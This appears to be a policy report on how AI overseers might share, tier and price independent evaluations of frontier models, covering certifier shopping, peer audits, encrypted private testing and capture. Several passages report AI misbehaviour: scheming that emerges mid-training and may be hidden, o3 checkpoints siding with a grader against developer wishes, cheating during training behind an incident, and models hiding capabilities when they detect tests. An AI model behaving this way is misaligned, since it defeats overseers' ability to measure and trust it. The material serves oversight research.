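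Undercover reporters later found certifiers that seemed willing to approve dangerous products even when little was hidden from them. In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip implant with flaws like those of a model already withdrawn from sale. A Czech notified body was ready to approve it. In 2014 the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as a proposed pelvic implant, and certifiers she consulted saw no serious obstacle to approving it.

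The reporters were looking for weak certifiers, so their results can't show how common they were. But even one lax certifier can let many dangerous devices through. Suppose 49 certifiers each miss 5% of dangerous devices and one misses 35%. If manufacturers choose at random, 5.6% of dangerous devices get a certificate, but if the makers of dangerous devices all choose the lax certifier, 35% do. This is forum shopping under a one-approval rule, and mutual recognition gives manufacturers more reason to do it because each approval covers every member's market.

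### Peer audits, suspension and spot checks

Supporters of mutual recognition reply that members can watch one another. In the EU, two member countries audit the drug inspectorate of a third. The FDA first observed such an audit when auditors from Britain and Norway examined Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017). After the PIP scandal, the EU introduced a similar check on notified bodies, in which experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority's assessment.

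Peer audits can reveal that an overseer lacks the right experts or ignores its own procedures. They are less likely to reveal that it is lenient with paying clients, because its staff will be stricter while auditors watch. AI evaluators could reduce this problem by letting auditors read full transcripts of past cases they choose at random, instead of watching a new evaluation that everyone has prepared for.

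Members also need the power to suspend recognition as soon as they have good reason to distrust a partner. Europe's grounding of the 737 MAX shows the benefit of this power, but EASA could review the aircraft itself only because it still had test pilots and engineers. An AI institute that had accepted another institute's results for years might have no staff left who could do its own tests. It should therefore keep examining some models itself, even if recognition makes that seem unnecessary.

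Spot checks keep these skills in use, but they add little direct protection. Suppose an overseer accepts a partner's verdict on 90% of models and re-examines a random 10% itself. If each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, the share that gets through falls only from 20% to 18.4%. Most of the benefit has to come from the partner's fear of being caught, or from what the overseer learns about the partner's weaknesses.

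The overseer could check suspicious cases first, as South Korea does when an audit lists serious faults, but a lax auditor who reports no faults will never trigger such a check. American officials avoid this problem by responding to whistleblowers' complaints, though they sometimes ask the original auditor to follow up, and the same people may miss the same fault again. A good scheme would check some cases at random as well as the suspicious ones, and would send different people. EU rules now require notified bodies to make a surprise visit to manufacturers of riskier devices at least once every five years, which would have made PIP's deception harder.

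### What AI overseers recognise so far

No AI overseer is yet required to accept another's verdict on a frontier model. The closest arrangements are clauses in state laws and several proposals for sharing evaluations.

| Arrangement | Status | What overseers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| California's clause on federal incident reporting | In force, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law | Compliance with equivalent federal rules |
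| Exceptions for some federal rules in New York and Illinois | Apply when those laws take effect in January 2027 | Compliance with those federal rules |
| Recognition between the EU AI Office and Britain's institute | Proposal | Evaluation results |
| Common contents for evaluation reports | Proposal | Enough information to judge another overseer's work |
| Joint tests and guidance by the international network of institutes | Under way, but not binding | Shared methods, with no duty to accept results |

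California's law lets its Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state will treat it as complying for as long as it does. This would end duplicate reporting, but the designated rules need not require a report to California. If a federal official wrongly dismissed an incident as minor, the state's experts might never hear about it. California could ask for a copy of each federal report, which would let its experts assess incidents themselves with little extra work.

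In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggested that the EU AI Office and the British institute could recognise each other's evaluation results and agree who would test which systems. They suggested that each should interpret the results for itself where methods were uncertain, and they expected the two to set some risk thresholds differently. This is close to accepting each other's data but reaching separate verdicts, which seems the right division for now.

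When they wrote, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so at first almost all the findings recognised would have been British. The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and some developers might give it less access if its findings became evidence for European enforcement. An agreement would have to settle in advance how the AI Office could use British results.

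In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) makes a more modest proposal. Overseers would agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, including the model version and the statistical tests used, in a list similar to the one in *Audit Cards*. A regulator in Tokyo could then check a European evaluation against its own standard. Christoph also proposes a simple accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. This would let overseers recognise an evaluator's competence without accepting any particular result.

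The international network would be a natural place to agree on such a format, since its members include the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. The UK, which is coordinating the network in 2026, had committed to producing guidance on best practice this year, according to Christoph. The network's guide to automated evaluation is a start, but it does not require anyone to accept a result.

### What AI testing still lacks

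Older mutual recognition schemes covered fairly stable standards. The FDA spent five years assessing European inspectorates, and the rules for running a clean drug factory changed slowly enough for that work to remain useful. But an AI test can become too easy, or too easy to cheat on, within months, so overseers should probably spend less effort approving particular tests and more on checking that an evaluator has competent staff and a sound way of replacing outdated tests.

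They also need comparable results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores for the same model until they compared their code and instructions. The device regulators had trouble using the same reports even after agreeing on a template and training the auditors. AI overseers could run a similar trial before signing any agreement. Several overseers would read the same evaluation reports, independently record whether each report gave enough evidence for a decision, and then record their verdicts. Unlike the device regulators, they should keep the comparison of verdicts and sort the disagreements by cause, because a disagreement about thresholds doesn't mean the report is bad.

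Finally, overseers need access to the same model version. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so the three institutes could test identical copies. For an unreleased model, an overseer depends on what the developer provides. One institute might test an early snapshot with its safety filters off while another receives a later version with the filters on, and testing the first would reveal little about the second.

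A developer could give each overseer a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Two overseers could then confirm that they had tested the same model without exchanging the files. They would also have to compare the instructions, filters and tools around the model, because the same model can behave very differently when these change. An overseer should stop recognising another's result when the developer retrains the model or gives it significantly more freedom to act, unless one of the two overseers has examined the change.

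## Tiered review: keeping repeated scrutiny for the highest risks

Most new models don't need two full examinations. A cheaper version of a model that writes marketing copy poses far less risk than a model that can plan laboratory work, and examining both equally would waste the time of examiners, who are hard to find. Under *tiered review*, riskier models get more scrutiny, including from more independent overseers. Unlike mutual recognition, tiered review leaves most models without any second opinion, even one taken from another overseer, so it depends heavily on correctly identifying the models that need more scrutiny.

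### How a tiered scheme works

A tiered scheme has four parts. Suppose a developer finishes a model that is unusually good at biology:

1. A *trigger*, such as a high score on a virology test, puts the model in the high tier.
2. One overseer carries out a *first review*.
3. A *condition* set in advance, such as a result close to the danger limit, brings in a second overseer with different methods.
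4. A *decision rule* settles what happens if the two disagree.

A tiered scheme can catch the first overseer's misses only if it sends the second overseer some of the models that the first has cleared. If the second overseer examines only models that the first has stopped, its review is an appeal, and the only change it can make is to release some of them. Letting the second overrule the first then amounts to a one-approval rule. If each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rule clears 28% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the first overseer alone.

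Developers already favour a loose form of tiering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, suggests that an outside check of the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. It suggests adding outsiders who use their own methods for a model near or past a threshold. It also reports that assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but under this approach the developer decides how close its model is to a threshold.

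### What should trigger a second review?

| Trigger | Advantage | How it can fail | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer size | Easy to check from company accounts | A small company builds a dangerous model | Split the company, or label spending differently |
| Training compute | Known before anyone tests the model | Better methods get the same ability from less computing | Stop just below the limit |
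| Measured capability | Closest to the danger itself | The tests fail to bring out what the model can do | Give the model poor instructions, or test a tamer version |
| Serious incident | Evidence from real use | It comes after the harm | Monitor less, or define incidents narrowly |
| Disagreement at the first stage | Points to hard cases | Overseers with the same blind spot agree | Show them all the same selective evidence |

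Tiering models by size or compute has an underrated advantage because nobody has to judge how dangerous each model is. Measured capability is more relevant but easier to manipulate. In Gujarat, many false pollution readings fell just under the legal limit, and a score just under a capability limit deserves the same suspicion. A scheme could reduce the temptation to manipulate scores by sending every model within a set distance of the limit to a second overseer.

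Testers may also measure the wrong model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that developers maintain many models and versions at once, so an auditor can correctly find the flagship product safe without examining an internal tool that has wider permissions. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after the developer relaxes a filter. A model's risk tier should expire under the same conditions.

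Even when reviewers choose the right model, they may test it at the wrong time. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through training and be hidden by the end, when most tests take place. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of work on AI oversight, also describes Apollo's experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, while an earlier version did so 40% of the time. The experiment shows that results from one version may not hold for another, but it doesn't confirm Apollo's concern about hidden scheming, because the behaviour was more common in the later version.

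OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows the weakness of waiting for something to go wrong before starting a review. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. A rule requiring OpenAI to refer such a rise to an outside overseer might have prompted a review before the break-in. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded it. Michael Chen, an AI adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services, called for a deeper outside review of that question. An incident should trigger a second review that covers both the first investigation's conclusions and whatever it left out.

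When two first-stage judgments already exist, for instance from the developer's safety team and one outside evaluator, disagreement between them is the trigger for further review that takes the least extra work. But at the error rates used above, 12% of dangerous models would be cleared by both overseers, so this trigger would miss them.

No single trigger seems good enough, so a scheme should move a model to the high tier if any of several fires. It should also use size or compute to set a minimum level of review that doesn't depend on test results. This will send some safe models to a second overseer unnecessarily, but that does less harm than missing a dangerous one.

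### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act, one of the frontier AI bills before Congress, sorts developers into tiers mainly by revenue and spending. Both cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The table shows the tiers in the version introduced in July 2026, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
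|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

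In a statement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor in July, defends tying coverage to AI investment because it spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. The spending test is also hard to dodge through accounting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that spending counts however a company books it, and predicts that the test will catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets. But the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory with no product and no affiliate with revenue could spend $5 billion on a frontier model and remain in the lowest tier.

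The thresholds may also become too high over time. The July text lets a Commerce Department official raise them, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training a dangerous model becomes cheaper, more of the companies that can build one will fall below the thresholds.

A very large developer gets two outside examiners. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the verifier checks whether the framework is adequate. The top tier therefore adds a harder question but no second opinion on either one. If the verifier wrongly approves a weak framework, the auditor can still correctly confirm that the company follows it. The developer also chooses its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one within the licensed group, although the bill would have a congressional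 watchdog report every year on verifiers' independence.

A verifier that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe can't stop the model, but has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one, and can renew the 90-day suspension. The Secretary can also suspend models from developers in the lowest tier, but those developers have no verifier, so the warning would have to come from someone else.

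By December, Trahan had revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier auditing, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. If it keeps the July version's annual audit, a developer large enough for Illinois's audit duty could need two audits of nearly the same framework, even though the bill was meant to reserve extra scrutiny for the highest risks. The two governments could avoid this by accepting the same audit report and each judging it separately.

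### Four levels of depth

Brundage and colleagues grade audits instead of developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, plus company statements taken largely on trust |
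| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Repeats of some company tests; checks that the audited model is the one in use |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; accounts of computing use that would expose large secret training runs |
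| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself, designed to catch deliberate deception |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and think the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they judged that neither of the top levels was yet feasible, describing AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The embedded assessments that began this autumn resemble AAL-2 in length and access, but most cover a narrower question than a whole company's practices.

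The levels grade the depth of an examination rather than the number of overseers, much as Common Criteria's levels do for security products. Five evaluators who each spend three weeks querying a model are still working at AAL-1, and one organisation can carry out an AAL-2 audit alone. Only the top two levels also require multiple overseers. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, and AAL-4 requires separate teams with no shared dependencies.

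A government with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between repeating a shallow audit and paying for a deeper one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a shallow (AAL-1) audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper (AAL-2) audit about $1 million or more. Two shallow audits could thus cost about as much as one deeper audit. If each shallow audit misses 20% of dangerous models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of dangerous models will get past both. The deeper audit is the better choice if it misses less than 12% and raises no more false alarms than the two shallow audits together.

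Shallow audits may well be correlated above 0.5, because none of them can detect a secret training run or a gap between the company's paperwork and its practice. At a correlation of 0.75, the two audits together would miss 16%. This suggests deepening the first review before adding a second, at least until the remaining mistakes come mostly from the auditor's judgment rather than missing evidence.

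### One evidence file, several verdicts

When a high-tier model does need several overseers, the developer could do much of the work once:

1. The overseers agree on what the evidence file must contain, such as model versions, test results, training records and incidents.
2. The developer assembles the file and gives every overseer the same copy.
3. Each overseer studies it alone, runs some private tests, and records a verdict with reasons.
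4. The overseers compare their reasons, and the decision rule settles any remaining dispute.

The private tests keep the overseers from depending entirely on the developer's evidence. They also stop the developer from training its model on the questions, but only if the developer can't see them. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface normally sends the developer every question in readable form.

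A trial published in August 2026 offers a way around this. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The questions and weights went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides had to approve the software before it ran. They could approve each other's secret code because the hidden parts could use only permitted operations with no network access. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a separate evaluation with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

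MINT Research reports several limits. Some of Google's code was too complex to inspect fully, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine, so the evaluators still had to trust the company to some extent. The model was small enough to run on one chip. The trial shows that the method can work, but outsiders learned nothing about Gemini's safety because AVERI gave its findings to Google privately and nobody published a score. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Overseers could probably reuse much of that work, so a second private test would be cheaper than the first.

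To see what private tests add, suppose two overseers separately judge a shared file that fails to reveal the danger in 10% of dangerous models. Each also misreads some of the evidence, and so misses 20% of dangerous models overall. About 11% then get past both, as with shared data under mutual recognition. Suppose each overseer also runs private tests that expose half of the dangers the file hides. Only 3.6% get past both if the two sets of tests fail independently, but 6.1% do if they fail on the same models. The overseers should therefore tell each other roughly what kind of test they plan, but keep the questions secret.

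A shared file leaves some errors strongly correlated:

- **Omissions.** If the developer leaves out an internal model or an alarming part of a training run, every overseer lacks it.
- **Faulty measurements.** If the company's monitors overlook an escape attempt, all the overseers will read the same clean log.
- **The wrong version.** Private tests on a model that differs from the one in use can all give the same false reassurance.
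- **Framing.** A summary that calls an event a harmless bug may influence everyone who reads it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence, and expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts needed to judge the most serious risks, with the company producing the rest. Extra overseers can correct each other's analysis of those facts, but not a false fact that they all take on trust. Each should therefore compare a different random sample of raw records with the file, and employees should have a protected way to report omissions. Both measures resemble safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose against selective disclosure.

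Overseers also need a policy for gaps in the evidence. If they fill a gap with their best guess, a developer with unusually bad results gains by withholding them. If they assume the worst, Shlegeris warns, readers can't take their risk estimates at face value, and the developer can dismiss them as ill-informed. Overseers could report both estimates, and the decision rule could use the worse one when the developer has no good reason for withholding the evidence.

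### When a dangerous model lands in the low tier

The main objection to tiered review is that a model placed in too low a tier skips the later checks that might have caught the mistake. This mistake is most likely with a model that hides what it can do.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A quick sorting test sends 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones to the high tier. Every model gets a full review from one overseer, and those in the high tier get a second from another. Each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones, and the two overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

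| Scheme | Second reviews | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer for every model | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Two overseers for every model | 1,000 | 12 | 131 |
| Tiers, with sorting errors unrelated to the overseers' errors | 170 | 13.6 | 94 |
| Tiers, with sorting that repeats the first overseer's errors | 170 | 20 | 90 |

If the sorting test's mistakes are unrelated to the first overseer's, tiering avoids 83% of the second reviews and lets through fewer than two extra dangerous models. If the test repeats the first overseer's mistakes, all 170 second reviews are wasted, because they go to models that the first overseer would have stopped anyway. The sorting test should therefore use different evidence from the first review, which is another reason to include size or compute among the triggers.

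Supporters of tiering can answer the objection by giving some low-tier models a random second review. Let q be the share of low-tier models that are dangerous, and s the chance that the second overseer recognises one. The number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qs),

or roughly 3/(qs). In the worst case in the table, the low tier holds 830 models, 20 of them dangerous, so q is 2.4%. If the second overseer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, it recognises 40% of what the first missed. It would take 310 random reviews to be 95% sure of finding a single mistake.

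| Dangerous models missed by the sorting test and first overseer | Reviews needed if the second overseer recognises 80% of them | Reviews needed if it recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 613 |
| 20% | 154 | 310 |
| 50% | 63 | 128 |

The whole industry probably releases fewer frontier models than that in a year. A small sample gives little reassurance either. If an overseer that recognises 40% of dangerous models finds none in 30 random reviews, then at the same level of confidence, as many as 24% of low-tier models could still be dangerous.

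Random reviews may still discourage cheating, as the re-checks in Gujarat seem to have done. If overseers picked one low-tier model in ten for a second review, a developer that pushed ten risky models into that tier would face a 65% chance of at least one being picked. But the threat of review doesn't prevent honest mistakes. To find those, overseers could sample smaller decisions, such as giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter. Developers make these decisions much more often than they release models, and each takes less time to check.

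Planting dangerous models would be more efficient still. The deliberately dangerous models suggested earlier for comparing large and small teams could also go through sorting and first review, without the examiners knowing which they were. If the examiners miss 20% of dangerous models, it takes 14 planted ones to have a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss, compared with 310 random reviews. If they miss 10%, it takes 29 planted models. A danger researchers know how to create may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so this test could understate the real miss rate. A high miss rate would be harder to dismiss. After any miss, whether exposed by a planted model or a random review, overseers should reopen every low-tier model they cleared with the same method, since the flaw may have let others through.

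## When independence is worth its price

Planting dangerous models could show overseers how often they make mistakes, but someone would still have to decide whether a second opinion was worth the money and delay. A simple decision rule expresses the mistakes, the expense and the delay in dollars.

### Pricing a second opinion

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, D the harm avoided by stopping a dangerous one, C the cost of the second review, and F the cost of wrongly stopping a safe model. If either overseer's objection stops the model, the second overseer is worth paying for when

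p·D·(fall in the chance of a miss) > C + (1 − p)·F·(rise in the chance of a false alarm).

By the earlier formulas, the chance of a miss falls by m(1 − m)(1 − r), and the chance of a false alarm rises by f(1 − f)(1 − r). The second review therefore pays if D is greater than

C / [p·m(1 − m)(1 − r)] + (1 − p)·F·f(1 − f) / [p·m(1 − m)].

In an invented example, p is 1%, C is $5 million, F is $100 million, and each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the second overseer lowers the chance of a miss by 8 percentage points and raises the chance of a false alarm by 4.5. The review and the extra false alarms cost about $9.5 million on average, so the review pays if D is above $11.8 billion. The table's first row uses these inputs, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

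| Chance the model is dangerous | Cost of stopping a safe model | Harm needed at r = 0 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $8.7 billion | $11.8 billion | $36.8 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $87 billion | $119 billion | $369 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $31.8 billion |
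| 1% | $1 billion | $58.8 billion | $61.9 billion | $86.9 billion |

The threshold rises with correlation because the second overseer changes fewer decisions for the same fee. Correlation reduces the extra dangers caught and the extra false alarms by the same proportion, so only the first part of the formula grows. In the main example, even a free review would need a D of about $5.6 billion, because fewer than 2% of the models that only the second overseer stops would be dangerous, and obeying its objection must still be worthwhile.

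American state laws on frontier AI count $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe. A second review to prevent harm of that size is worth its cost in only one cell of the table, where the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the overseers' errors are uncorrelated. D is an average over dangerous models, so if only one in twenty of them ever caused a disaster, that disaster would have to cost about $236 billion to justify a second review at a correlation of 0.5.

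A recent case suggests that F may be higher than $100 million. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Spread over 18 days, $100 million is about $5.6 million a day, which is probably less than a leading developer would lose. But the public loses less than the developer, because many users can switch to a rival's model.

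### Five hard cases

**Irreversible harm.** If a model could contribute to human extinction, the rule justifies a second overseer for almost any values of the other inputs. At a correlation of 0.5, even a one-in-100,000 chance of danger would justify the review for any harm above about $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual world output. The same reasoning would justify adding more overseers until no experts were left. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer could reduce the risk more by spending the $5 million on something else, such as security against theft.

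Extra overseers also stop helping at some point. Reliability engineers use the term *beta factor* for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) explains. If half of each overseer's misses have a cause common to all the overseers, at least 10% of dangerous models will get past them, however many overseers there are. The paper also cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

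**A model with published weights.** Once anyone can download a model, an overseer's objection can't stop people from using it. A second review can then reduce harm only by producing a warning, which might, for instance, prompt DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully. The review is cheaper because evaluators don't need the developer's permission. Suppose it costs $1 million, a warning prevents 5% of the harm, and a mistaken warning costs nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, the total harm at stake would have to exceed $25 billion for the review to be worth its cost, more than twice the figure in the main example. The second overseer should therefore examine the model before the developer publishes it.

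**A small developer with a narrow product.** A start-up sells software for reading dental X-rays, built on a large company's model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the product is dangerous, with $50 million of harm at stake, and that a second review costs $100,000 and a wrongful stop $2 million. At a correlation of 0.5, the second review would prevent $40,000 of expected harm and cost about $189,000, including false alarms. Reviewing the underlying model twice would do more good. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model can't be fully credible unless someone has audited that model too. If 1,000 products used the model, a $5 million review would cost $5,000 per product. But a small company's narrow product can still be very dangerous, as a tool for designing viruses might be, so the harm at stake is a better guide than the company's size to whether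 a second review is worthwhile.

**Independence can be worth its price when an overseer may be captured**, meaning that it serves the company it is supposed to check. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a firm that can bribe officials to hide its carelessness. If one agency both inspects the firm and investigates its accidents, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, which makes corruption cheaper. A separate accident investigator may expose both the carelessness and the corrupt deal. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) also found that dividing regulation among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture.

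Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, run airports, license airlines and investigate accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board to investigate accidents. AI evaluators are more likely to want continued access than bribes, but the same division would help. The evaluator that cleared a model shouldn't lead the investigation if the model later causes an accident.

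In the main example, suppose each overseer has a 10% chance of being captured and clearing everything. If one overseer's capture and other errors are unrelated to the other's, the harm needed to justify a second overseer falls from $8.7 billion to $6.5 billion. If the same pressure always captures both or neither, the harm needed rises to $9.0 billion. A second overseer therefore helps against capture only if it doesn't depend on the same people as the first for money and access.

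If a safe AI system would save 20 hospital patients a week, mistakenly stopping it for 13 weeks would lead to 260 deaths, a loss of $2.6 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. At a correlation of 0.5, the second review would be worthwhile only if D exceeded about $151 billion. Shortening the stop to two weeks would lower this threshold to about $28.5 billion. Overseers could reduce the harm further by blocking only the disputed use, such as help with virology, and letting hospitals keep using the system. A government that wants second opinions on useful models should therefore also fund a quick way to resolve objections.

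### One strong overseer or several?

Some American proposals would create a single main overseer. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. They point out that AI depends on cloud computing, data brokers, search engines and app stores, which the government never properly regulated.

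The best argument for one well-funded overseer has five premises:

1. A large team uses scarce experts better than several small ones.
2. Some dangers cross specialties, so one body should see all the evidence.
3. A developer can't shop for leniency if there is only one overseer.
4. Extra money does more good when it improves that overseer than when it pays for a second.
5. The overseer will remain competent and honest.

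Research on bank supervision supports the first and third premises. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), which analysed a large set of countries, found that centralised supervision offers economies of scale and gives banks fewer chances to play supervisors off against each other. It also noted that a central supervisor may be less specialised and further from the banks. *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision* (Abrams and Taylor, 2000) also counted economies of scale among the strongest arguments for a single regulator, but warned that a badly managed merger could leave a country with less capacity than before. This risk is serious for AI because existing evaluators could lose people they can't easily replace.

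The second premise has some support from theory. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) modelled agencies with competing missions, after American reforms had split up the agencies blamed for the Gulf oil spill and the housing crash. Competing missions made an agency perform worse, but keeping them in one agency could still be better if the underlying work needed close coordination. The earlier example of a model that hacks a laboratory is a problem of this kind.

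The fourth premise depends on how much a single team would improve with more money. Spending $5 million on the first overseer is the better choice if it cuts that overseer's misses from 20% to below about 14% without adding false alarms, but nobody knows whether it would. The 14% threshold assumes that D is $20 billion, the correlation is 0.5 and the other inputs match the main example.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because a government or company has to pressure only one body if there is a single overseer. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

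The best argument for several overseers also needs five premises:

1. Every overseer has blind spots it can't find by itself.
2. A second overseer would notice some of them.
3. Someone will act on its objections.
4. Its experts won't come at the first overseer's expense.
5. The harm is large enough to outweigh the extra false alarms.

There is some direct evidence for the first two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme. The reviewers built on several possible weaknesses DeepMind had already identified and added more. They objected that the company relied on human oversight without saying what this would involve in practice. They also pointed out that AI systems can work faster than human employees and are more likely to all make the same mistake. These objections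 expose gaps in the argument but don't show that the model was dangerous.

The second premise fails if all the overseers do the same kind of work. Apollo Research says that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Five evaluators who tested only finished models would all have missed it.

The third and fourth premises depend on policy. If developers can ignore objections, or if the second body hires away the first one's only virologist, extra overseers may leave the public less protected.

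| What the choice depends on | Favours one overseer | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | High | Low |
| Source of the second team's experts | The first team | New recruits |
| Effect of more money on one team | Large fall in misses | Small fall |
| Risk of capture | Low, or shared by every overseer | High, with separate sources of pressure |
| Harm compared with the cost of a wrongful stop | Small | Large |

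Most of these are questions of fact, so two people who are equally worried about AI could reasonably disagree about how many overseers to have. Only the last also depends on value judgments, such as how to weigh deaths from a disaster against deaths from delay.

### What the rule leaves out

Precise thresholds overstate how much anyone knows. In the main example at a correlation of 0.5, changing only the miss rate to 5% raises the harm needed to justify a second overseer from $11.8 billion to about $40 billion, while a miss rate of 40% lowers it to $7.9 billion. A second overseer is therefore worth more when the first is fairly unreliable, but an unreliable overseer may be hard to recognise. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that some models hide what they can do when they detect a test, so an overseer's record on staged tests may overstate its reliability.

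Correlation is equally hard to measure, but safety engineers can estimate the share of failures with a common cause by working through a structured checklist. A checklist for AI overseers could cover whether they share a donor, a test set, an AI grader or the developer's summary of the evidence. The answers could show that a second overseer was nearly a copy of the first, though they wouldn't give an exact value for r.

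The rule also counts only errors, so it leaves out public trust. In September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

Curi reports that evaluators face distrust too. When two overseers with different backers agree, they may persuade more of the public, because people who distrust one may trust the other. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make businesses more willing to use AI and insurers more willing to cover it. But if both overseers have the same blind spots, their agreement could win unwarranted trust and lead people to rely too heavily on a dangerous model.

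A third omission is what overseers learn from comparing results. Suppose two reviews disagree, and finding out why helps an overseer reduce its miss rate from 20% to 18%. Over the next ten models, with p at 1% and D at $10 billion, this would prevent $20 million of expected harm, four times the cost of one review in the main example.

Overseers can also learn by comparing companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several developers can spot patterns and spread good practices. This is a reason to let one evaluator examine several developers, which doesn't require more evaluators. A rule barring evaluators from working with rival companies would make this learning much harder.

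### What to share and what to keep separate

The formula divides the review's cost, C, by 1 − r, the share of independence left. Sharing paperwork lowers C and should leave r almost unchanged. Sharing tests also lowers C, but it can raise r. In the main example, suppose sharing tests cuts the cost of the second review from $5 million to $2 million and raises the correlation r from 0.5 to 0.8. These changes cancel out, so the harm needed to justify the review stays at $11.8 billion, but the review now catches only 40% as many extra dangerous models.

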